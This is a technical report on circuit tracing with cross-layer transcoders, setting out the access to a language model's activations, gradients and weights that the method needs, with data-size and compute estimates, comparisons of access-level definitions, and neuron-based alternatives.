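# What circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders needs from the model it studies

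## What circuit tracing does and what access means

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining a single output of a language model. A researcher picks a prompt and the word the model produced next, then computes a graph whose nodes are, ideally, recognisable concepts and whose arrows show how much one concept strengthened or weakened another. Later work builds on the version in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. The researcher has to record and change values inside the model while it runs, which takes more access than sending it text and reading its replies. This is a problem when the model belongs to a company that keeps it closed.

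### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds the result to them. At any depth, the vector at a given position is therefore the original token's vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

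A layer has two main parts, and they act in turn. Writing x for the residual stream at one token position, the layer computes:

x′ = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws from each earlier one, and separately applies an OV matrix, a linear map that determines what information is carried across. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a head at the last word might attend mostly to "Jordan", and its OV matrix would determine which part of the information stored there arrives. The attention pattern changes with every prompt, while the OV matrix is part of the model's weights and stays the same.

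The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons computes a weighted sum of the entries in that position's vector and applies a nonlinearity, which in the simplest case outputs zero when the sum is below a threshold. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. The two equations leave out normalization. Before a part of the layer uses a vector, the model usually divides it by a number computed from the vector itself. This number, the normalization denominator, differs from prompt to prompt, as the attention pattern does.

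### From neurons to features

Listing the neurons that fired and working out what each one stands for mostly fails to explain such a model, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

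Researchers therefore look for features, sparsely active units that ideally stand for one concept each. The older tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) from a small set of active features. It describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the MLP block turned its input into its output. Following a feature through the block still requires going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

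A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can stand in for the block and its features can be studied instead of the block's neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes when it is active. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda took a feature from the first MLP block of GPT2-small, an early and small OpenAI model, and calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature evidently responds to Polish and similar surnames. They could learn this from the feature's vectors alone, without looking at any example text.

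In a blind comparison on one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Because the sample was small and the researchers did the judging themselves, the result supports little more than the claim that transcoder features are no harder to understand than sparse autoencoder features. It does not show that they are easier.

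A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas a feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. CLTs are designed this way to reduce duplication. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, a concept that persists through the model tends to reappear as a separate feature in each layer's PLT, which fills the graph with copies. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

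In the same example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the tidier CLT graph did not show. If the original model does work that way, the CLT graph is wrong about part of the mechanism, even though its answer is correct.

### The pipeline

From start to finish the work has five stages.

1. Collect activations. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records what enters and leaves the MLP block at every layer.
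2. Train the transcoder on those records and label its features. A label usually comes from the passages on which a feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes.
3. Run the prompt of interest through the original model. This gives the active features, the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the error terms, which are whatever part of each MLP output the transcoder failed to reproduce.
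4. Compute the attribution graph. A backward pass, the procedure that works out how a quantity late in the network depends on earlier ones, gives the direct effect of every earlier node on a chosen feature or logit. The researcher repeats this for one target after another and then prunes the result, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.
5. Test the graph by intervention. The researcher changes a feature's activation inside the original model and checks whether later features and the output move as the graph predicts.

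Ameisen and colleagues summarize the method in four steps: decomposition, description, interaction, and validation. This report treats collecting activations as a separate step because an outsider meets the first obstacle there, before any transcoder exists.

In one worked example, researchers gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right place, then to a group of "say DAG" features and the output. The researchers tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the later "say DA" features, as expected from the graph.

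The word "National" had little influence in the graph, although the model clearly had to take account of the N already in the text. The researchers guess that "National" matters mostly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method takes as given and doesn't explain.

### Where the method came from

Others had suggested transcoders before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues turned them into a way of finding circuits. They trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their algorithm starts from one feature, finds the few earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeats the procedure on those. It accounts for attention heads by using their OV matrices and the attention patterns computed on the prompt. One of their tests was on the part of GPT2-small that handles "greater than" comparisons, which other researchers had already studied by different means.

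Ameisen and colleagues say their core logic is essentially the same. They added the cross-layer design, nodes for the error terms, a pruning rule that applies to the whole graph at once, and an interactive viewer. They applied the method to the small 18-layer research model from the acronym example and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that a companion paper examines in nine case studies.

Anthropic trained both of these models and did the research itself. A team inside the company can read or change any number in the network, or run any calculation through it, so it had no reason to separate the access the method needs from the access it already had. The published description covers the mathematics and engineering in detail but doesn't list what someone who has to ask for access would need.

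The use of circuit tracing has spread. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that take images as well as text. *CRaFT* (2026) uses cross-layer transcoders to identify the features behind a model's refusals so that they can be steered.

### Four access primitives

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides the access an outside researcher might ask for into five types: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining background information such as training data. Interpretability research relies on inspecting and modifying internals. The paper also reviews 66 AI safety papers using these categories, 25 of them on interpretability. Of those 25, 14 studied models the researchers had internal access to, nine studied open-source models, two mixed several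 kinds of access, and none relied on an API (a programming interface to a model on someone else's servers) alone.

For circuit tracing, four basic operations cover the ground. The term for them here is access primitives.

- Read activations: obtain the numbers that the model computes at a chosen point while processing a given input.
- Write activations: replace those numbers with others and let the model carry on from there.
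- Run a backward pass: choose a quantity somewhere in the model and find out how it depends on values earlier in the computation.
- Obtain weights: receive a copy of the model's parameters.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give much the same list in *NNsight and NDIF*, a paper on research software. They observe that experiments on model internals share one pattern, in which the researcher inserts code between the steps of the network to inspect values, intervene on them, collect gradients or modify parameters.

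Someone with the weights and enough hardware can perform the other three primitives themselves, but a researcher without the weights may have one and not another. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can learn something by setting part of a model to zero without seeing the values that were there, which is writing without reading. A researcher might also train a small classifier on activations that never leave the owner's servers. Where the computation happens and which results the researcher can take away are therefore separate questions from which primitives the researcher can use.

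### Why the usual levels are too coarse

Discussions of access to closed models mostly use three levels instead. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the standard definitions. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets a user run arbitrary processes on the model but not copy its parameters. This is the first three primitives above without the fourth.

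Later papers use the same names for access levels but define them differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels that they hope will clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a British defence think tank, adopts those levels and improves on them by separating reading a model's internals from writing to them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is written for investigators of AI incidents and uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs and prompts but not to the model's internals.

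| Source | Activations under grey-box access | Where gradients fall | Where fine-tuning falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Can include inner neuron activations | White-box | White-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | Inner neuron activations | White-box | Grey-box on custom data, white-box with a custom loss |
| Hurel and colleagues | Partial access to selected activations | White-box | Grey-box |
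| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | None | Not specified | Not specified |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their levels a "coarse procedural shorthand", and Hurel and colleagues concede that the field has no standard. Even if everyone agreed on one row of the table, a researcher couldn't tell from it whether circuit tracing is possible.

Access to "activations" can mean several things, and not all of them are enough to train a CLT. A company could return the residual stream at one middle layer and fairly claim to offer grey-box access. That is enough to train a simple classifier or a sparse autoencoder for that layer, but a CLT needs activations from every layer. The kind of activation matters too. A transcoder learns from the vectors that enter and leave the MLP block. Bucknall and Trager define an MLP activation as the value of a neuron after its nonlinearity, and list the residual stream as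 a separate item. Those neuron values come between the block's input and output, and a researcher needs the block's output weights to calculate from them what the block adds to the stream.

The gap between what access papers describe and what circuit tracing needs is larger for gradients. Bucknall and Trager mean the gradients of a loss function with respect to the model's weights, and Charnock and colleagues describe gradients as "training signals". Such a gradient is computed backward from a score of how wrong the model's output was to the model's parameters. Circuit tracing needs a backward pass that starts from the encoder vector of one feature, at one layer and position, and ends at the residual stream at earlier layers and positions. This pass has to treat the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs as constants, which makes the effects in the graph linear.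 An interface that offered only the gradient of a fixed loss would count as gradient access, but it couldn't be used to compute any edge between two features.

Write access to a model's activations can also be too limited. In their interventions, Ameisen and colleagues replace MLP outputs across a range of layers while holding the attention patterns at their original values. Permission to add a vector at one layer, the simplest form of steering, doesn't allow this.

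*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks which research and auditing methods become possible at each level of access between black-box and white-box. For circuit tracing, we can ask more specific questions. At which layers and positions does each stage have to read, write or run a backward pass, and what goes wrong if it can't? Could a company provide all of this access through an interface without releasing the weights, or would the outputs reveal them?

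## MLP inputs and outputs at every layer

Circuit tracing requires a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained for the model. Training one takes a very large set of records, each describing what the model's MLP blocks do on one token. Ameisen and colleagues define a CLT with equations that determine what each record must contain.

### The equations

Take one token and number the model's layers from 1 to L. Let xₗ be the vector that enters the MLP block at layer l, and yₗ the vector that comes out. Each layer has an encoder matrix Eₗ, whose rows are the encoder vectors of the features that read there. The activations of those features are

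aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a number as it is if it lies above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output at layer l from the features of that layer and of all earlier layers:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here Dₖₗ is the decoder matrix that maps the features at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. In a 26-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has 24 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 26.

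Training adjusts the matrices to make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the true and reconstructed outputs, summed over layers. In the sparsity penalty, aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i at layer l, and dₗᵢ is the concatenation of that feature's decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty regardless of its exact strength, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. Without the factor ‖dₗᵢ‖, the network could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

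In the equations, xₗ and yₗ come from the model under study and everything else belongs to the transcoder. The researcher needs both vectors at every layer for the same token, because the reconstruction at layer 20, for example, uses features from layers 1 to 20. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model, and calls the 2L vectors for one token an "activation group".

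Suppose a company returned these vectors for every layer except layer 10. Without x₁₀, the CLT could have no features that read at layer 10, so the reconstructions at all later layers would lose those features' contributions. Without y₁₀, the CLT could not be trained to reconstruct the MLP output at layer 10, and the graph would be missing that layer's output.

Other recipes mostly need the same records. Zhuo and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty and keep the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release of transcoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, adds a linear shortcut from each MLP block's input to its output. Both train on the same xₗ and yₗ.

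McDougall and colleagues apply a further, optional step to a few of their models. They put the reconstruction back into the language model, compare the resulting next-token predictions with the original ones, and send gradients back through the language model to improve the match. This needs write access and backward passes during training, while the two losses above need only read access. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, report unstable and noisy results when they directly optimized a measure of graph quality instead of reconstruction error.

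The vectors also need rescaling before training. Their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude from layer to layer, as McDougall and colleagues point out, so the layers with the longest vectors would dominate a plain sum of squared errors. Researchers usually divide each layer's vectors by one fixed number, which they can estimate from the data. Unlike the model's own normalization denominators, this number doesn't change with every token. Zhuo and colleagues also discard any token whose vectors at some layer are more than 20 times as long as the average in its batch. Nearly all of these are the first token of a sequence. A provider that rescaled or clipped the activations before returning them could make this filtering impossible.

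### Where in the layer to read

Interpretability software reads activations at hook points, named places in the model where it can copy out a vector. An interface may not offer a hook on the MLP block itself, but in an ordinary layer the researcher can do without one. In the notation of the previous section, x is the stream at the start of the layer, x′ the stream after attention and x″ the stream after the MLP block, so

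MLP output = x″ − x′

Reading the stream at two places per layer, between attention and the MLP block and again at the end, therefore gives both vectors.

A researcher who reads the residual stream only at the ends of layers can't recover the MLP inputs and outputs. The difference between the stream at the end of one layer, x, and at the end of the next, x″, is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, and the two can't be separated from the sum alone. The MLP block's input, x′, is also missing. Recording either the attention output or the MLP output at each layer solves both problems. Adding the attention output to x gives x′, and subtracting x′ from x″ then gives the MLP output. If the researcher records the MLP output instead, subtracting it from x″ gives x′.

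Recovering the MLP output by subtraction can lose precision. Many models run in a two-byte number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. If the residual stream vectors are much larger in norm than the MLP output, rounding them before subtracting can lose a good part of that output. Reading the output directly is better where the interface allows it.

Some models run attention and the MLP block in parallel, both taking x, the stream at the start of the layer, as input. This makes the MLP block's input easy to get, but the researcher has to read either the attention output or the MLP output separately because there is no point in the stream between the two blocks.

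"The MLP input" can mean the vector before or after normalization. Gemma models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. McDougall and colleagues take the input for their transcoders just after this step. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, part of the same release, describes the CLTs as working from the residual stream "just before each MLP layer", which could mean before or after normalization. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists an open CLT on Gemma 2 2B that reads from "Resid Mid", the residual stream between attention and the MLP block.

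The vector from before normalization is the safer one to ask for. A researcher who has it can divide it by its root mean square. An outsider may not have the gains, which are weights, but the encoder can absorb them, since scaling each entry and then multiplying by a matrix is the same as multiplying by a different matrix. The vector from after normalization is enough to train on, because it is what the MLP block receives. But normalization discards the vector's original length, so the researcher can't recover the residual stream from it or use it in the subtraction.

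Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalize the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* mentions "some discussion" about exactly which activations the transcoders use, and specifies that they reconstruct the vector the layer adds to the stream, after the second normalization. An interface that returned the block's raw output would give a vector with the wrong magnitude and, because of the normalization's gains, usually the wrong direction too. Computing x″ − x′ gives the correct vector.

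In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block is a set of smaller MLPs, the experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. A transcoder can replace the whole block, including the router. Its input is the vector that reaches the router and its target is the experts' combined output. Both are as wide as the residual stream, so the records are no larger than for an ordinary model of the same width and depth. The researcher doesn't need to know which experts ran. A sparse network may not imitate a router well, and the open CLTs in this section, for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, don't test this because they all replace ordinary MLP blocks.

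### How much data this is

The size of one record is easy to work out:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × width × bytes per number

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Varma and colleagues, 2024) lists 26 layers for Gemma 2 2B and 42 for Gemma 2 9B. The 2B model's residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, storing the MLP input and output at every layer takes 2 × 26 × 2,304 × 2 = 239,616 bytes per token, or about 240 TB for a billion tokens.

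| Model | Layers | Width | Data per token | Training tokens | Total at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131 KB | 300 million (Draye and colleagues) | 39 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 240 KB | 1 billion (estimate by Ameisen and colleagues) | 240 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 602 KB | 3 billion (estimate by Ameisen and colleagues) | 1.8 PB |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4,096 | 590 KB | 3.2 billion (Zhuo and colleagues) | 1.9 PB |

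These models are small by current standards. For their two largest runs, Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens on the 18-layer research model and about 16 billion on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 18-layer model has no MLP block in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. Anthropic hasn't published the width of either model or the depth of Haiku, so nobody outside the company can fill in their rows.

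The only published cache size for a CLT run of this kind doesn't match the formula. Draye and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens of Llama-3.2-1B and report roughly 20 TB of stored activations, which they cut to around 4 TB by storing each number in one byte and then compressing the files. The formula gives 39 TB at two bytes per number and about 20 TB at one byte. A two-byte cache would also take about 20 TB if it held only the inputs or only the outputs, but training a transcoder requires both.

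The compression figures are also inconsistent. Draye and colleagues report a best reduction of 3.6 times, but going from 20 TB to 4 TB is a factor of five. If 3.6 is correct and the starting point is 39 TB, the compressed cache would be about 11 TB, which is the safer figure for planning a similar run. Draye and colleagues also report that one-byte storage introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error in the activations, before any error from the transcoder.

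### Storing, streaming and shuffling

A researcher can save the activations first and train on the files afterwards, or run the model during training and discard each batch after use. Ameisen and colleagues store their activations on a distributed file system. Zhuo and colleagues generate theirs during training, which avoids storing nearly two petabytes of data.

Whether to cache activations or recompute them depends on how often they are reused. Draye and colleagues timed both methods and found that reading from a cache is the fastest, but building the cache takes time, so caching is faster overall only after a certain number of reuses. Reuse is common because no one can predict from λ how sparse a CLT trained with the JumpReLU recipe will be, and Zhuo and colleagues describe having to train repeatedly to find a good setting. Without a cache that every attempt can read, the language model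 has to run over the whole corpus again each time, and an outsider using someone else's model would probably pay for every run.

An outsider also has to transfer the activations. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 240 TB for Gemma 2 2B would take a little over two days and the 1.8 PB for Gemma 2 9B nearly 17. Streaming the activations straight into the training run avoids storing them, but the connection has to keep up with training. The Llama run processed 300 million tokens in 17 hours, or about 4,900 per second. At 131 KB per token, keeping that single eight-GPU machine busy would take about 640 MB per second. *decode-clt*, another CLT training library, can stream saved activations from a server to the training machines. A provider could also avoid the transfer by training the transcoder on its own servers.

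The order of the tokens also affects training. Consecutive tokens in a document are about the same thing, and their activations are similar. A batch taken from one passage about tax law would push the CLT toward features for tax law, and the next batch would push it toward other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore shuffle their data at the token level, and report that performance is significantly worse without this step. The shuffle keeps all 2L vectors of each token together, because training depends on their staying matched.

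A full shuffle needs all the data in one place, which a cache provides. Zhuo and colleagues approximate a full shuffle while generating the data during training. They run the model on a sequence, keep the records for 512 randomly chosen tokens, and add them to a buffer of 163,840 records. Each training batch takes 8,192 records at random from the buffer, and new records replace them. By the formula, this buffer holds about 97 GB at two bytes per number, which fits in the memory of a large server.

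The same trick would help someone who accesses the model through an interface. The model has to process every token of a passage, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, but the provider needs to return the MLP inputs and outputs only at the sampled positions. If the interface always returned them for whole sequences, most of the data transferred for long documents would go unused.

The interface also has to accept the text used to train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on ordinary pretraining text for the 18-layer model, which had only been pretrained, and on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data for Haiku. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took prompts that real users had written and had each model write its own replies. Zhuo and colleagues mixed web-style text, written-out reasoning and instructions with answers in a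 ratio of 5 to 2 to 1. A chat interface that wraps every input as a user's message would prevent the researcher from recording activations on plain documents or on the model's earlier replies.

### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much computing time it would take to train a CLT for two open models. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features and a billion training tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre GPU, running at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the estimate is 3,844 hours. Gemma 2 9B has about four times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, but its CLT would take about 18 times as long to train.

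The increase comes partly from the larger number of features and tokens, and partly from the design of the CLT. Every layer's features write to every later layer, so the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained has 32,768 features at each of 36 layers. Its matrices add up to about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it explains.

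Google trained single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. Even for these, McDougall and colleagues saved time by starting from the features of trained single-layer models. They went through the layers in order and skipped any feature that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

Only a few hundred features are active on a token, so most of the decoder arithmetic multiplies by zero and can be skipped. Zhuo and colleagues cut a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 seconds to 0.36 by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features and changing how they split the work among GPUs. Draye and colleagues use a similar shortcut once their CLT has become sparse enough. Their Llama run, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

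Running the language model to collect the data takes far less compute than training the CLT. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For Gemma 2 2B and a billion tokens, that is about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a little over 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁰ that Ameisen and colleagues allow for training the CLT. Recording every layer instead of one doesn't add to this, since the model computes all the layers anyway. A provider's burden would mostly be moving and storing the data. Sharing the data would also be a risk, because pairs of inputs and outputs that can train a transcoder can also train a copy of the MLP blocks.

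### Labelling the features

Training leaves the features without labels. Finding the passages on which each one is most active means running the model over a corpus again.

In CLT-Forge, each GPU worker holds a share of the encoder vectors and computes their activations over a stream of perhaps 10 million tokens. For each feature, it keeps a running list of the passages with the highest activations and the tokens that activated it. A language model can then describe the feature from this list. Ameisen and colleagues also show passages with weaker activations, because a feature that responds strongly to only one thing may respond weakly to several. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.

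Labelling features requires less access than training because it uses only the encoder, which needs the MLP inputs but not the outputs. For Llama-3.2-1B, the inputs for 10 million tokens take up about 0.7 TB. The shuffled records from training are a poor substitute for a fresh pass unless the researcher has kept track of where each token came from, since labelling a feature requires seeing the text around each activation. Rare features require more text, since one that fires once in a million tokens would have only about ten examples in 10 million tokens.

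For features late in the model, the most useful clue is often the list of output tokens they promote. Ameisen and colleagues compute this list by passing a feature's decoder vectors through the unembedding, the weight matrix that turns the final vector into logits. A researcher without access to the unembedding would need another way to learn how a direction in the stream changes the logits, such as a backward pass from each logit of interest, or would have to label those features from example texts alone.

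Labeling features only when a graph needs them saves less work than one might expect. A graph may include only a few hundred features after pruning, but finding the best examples for even one feature takes a pass over the whole corpus.

### Borrowing a transcoder, or using a simpler one

Most people who trace circuits in open models today use transcoders that someone else has trained. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models save, update and look up facts about a user. It uses ready-made per-layer transcoders for four Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Google's transcoders for two Gemma 3 models. The paper finds that in both families, features for deciding what to do with a stored fact already influence the output of the smallest model, while features for extracting facts first have a detectable effect at 4 billion parameters.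 Training a new transcoder for each of the six models would have taken far more compute.

But a transcoder fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, so whoever trains it needs access to those activations. For a closed model, either the provider has to train the transcoder or an outsider has to get the activations.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need the same 2L vectors, because a full attribution graph needs a transcoder at every layer and each one trains on the MLP input and output at its layer. The only difference is that vectors from different layers don't have to come from the same token, since each transcoder trains separately. A researcher could collect layer 5 this week and layer 6 next week from different text. A PLT also has far fewer decoder parameters than a CLT with the same number of features, but Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well as PLTs or better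 for the same training compute, because they need fewer features.

PLTs also produce worse graphs than a CLT. On an example prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, each with 10 million features in total. On another example, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed only through features in the CLT graph, compared with 37% in the PLT graph. The rest went through error terms.

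### Doing without a transcoder

The more radical alternative is to go back to the model's own neurons, despite their polysemanticity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers gave up on neurons too soon, partly because they tested the wrong vectors. Many comparisons treated the entries of the MLP block's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead use the values between the block's nonlinearity and its final matrix, where each number belongs to one neuron.

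Their main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They measure how much more strongly the model predicts "are" than "is" when given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents". They use four sentence patterns, including harder ones like "The secretaries near the cars", with 300 pairs of sentences per pattern for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. They score every neuron, keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and set each of the others to its average activation. If the circuit is good, the model still favors the same verb after this change, but no longer does when the circuit's own neurons are set to their averages instead.

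The score is a neuron's activation, or the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by a gradient that measures how much the neuron affects the answer. The gradient comes from one backward pass that treats attention patterns, normalization denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, much as a CLT graph does. With an older scoring method that needs ten backward passes, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The new score closed that remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result.

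Connections between neurons are harder to reduce to a small set. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to preserve a little over 80% of the behaviour.

They also repeated a well-known case from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

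This is good evidence that neurons can support a circuit analysis, but weaker evidence that they can replace a CLT, because the agreement test compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features and the Dallas circuit uses a hand-picked tenth of the neurons that the method found. When Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with CLTs and PLTs on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, neurons did much worse than both. As Arora and colleagues object, though, that comparison selected neurons only by whether their activations were above a cutoff, without using gradients to identify the ones that mattered.

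*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain how both results can hold. The paper examines 13 open transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. Such features are a minority of the dictionary, but in the later layers they account for about half of all feature activity, and for more than 80% in the largest Gemma 3 model. Much of what a transcoder finds in those layers was therefore already available in the neurons. The remaining features differ more between training runs, which makes it harder to argue that they reflect something definite in the model.

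When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and set the rest to zero, the model's predictions became much worse. After they trained a small linear correction on each block's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the MLP outputs were less accurate. This correction requires training, but a single matrix per layer, as wide as the residual stream, has far fewer parameters than a CLT.

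Neurons are poor at detecting narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most. The feature responded to the phrase 75.6% of the time and the neuron almost never did. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, did better at 20.1%, perhaps because the model has many more of them. In the early layers, neurons and transcoder features have much less in common, so researchers who need to follow specific words or names from the beginning of the model have more reason to use a transcoder.

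Tracing circuits through neurons instead of transcoder features requires much less data from the model but deeper access to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so at two bytes per number, their activations take about 0.9 MB per token, or 18 MB for a 20-token prompt. The researcher doesn't need to run a corpus of billions of tokens through the model. However, the interface has to expose values inside the MLP block, which the residual stream doesn't contain, and run a backward pass with custom rules through the block's nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this because the gradient never has to enter the block.

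Circuits made of neurons still need labels. Arora and colleagues could read their circuits because an earlier project had described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That project had a language model propose 20 descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. For a closed model, an outsider would first have to run the corpus through the model and write those descriptions.

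## Frozen attention patterns and normalization

Once transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next are the softmax that forms each attention pattern and the division in each normalization. Circuit tracing fixes the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values the model computed on the prompt, so the total input to a feature is a sum with one term for each source.

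### Why the values have to stay fixed

In an attention head, each position's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. The softmax function exponentiates all of i's scores and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at position i is then

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

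where Aᵢⱼ is the weight on position j, OV is the head's OV matrix and xⱼ is the normalized stream at j. With the weights held constant, doubling a feature's contribution to xⱼ doubles what arrives from it at i. In the running model, the same change would also alter j's key and therefore its score. Since the weights have to add up to one, the weight on every other position would move too.

To see the problem with normalization, suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and one feature has written 3 into the first while another has written 4 into the second. Normalization divides the vector by its length, as RMSNorm does up to a constant factor. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the result is (0.6, 0.8). Normalizing each feature's contribution separately gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1) instead. With the denominator held at 5, the contributions are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8),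 which add up to the correct result.

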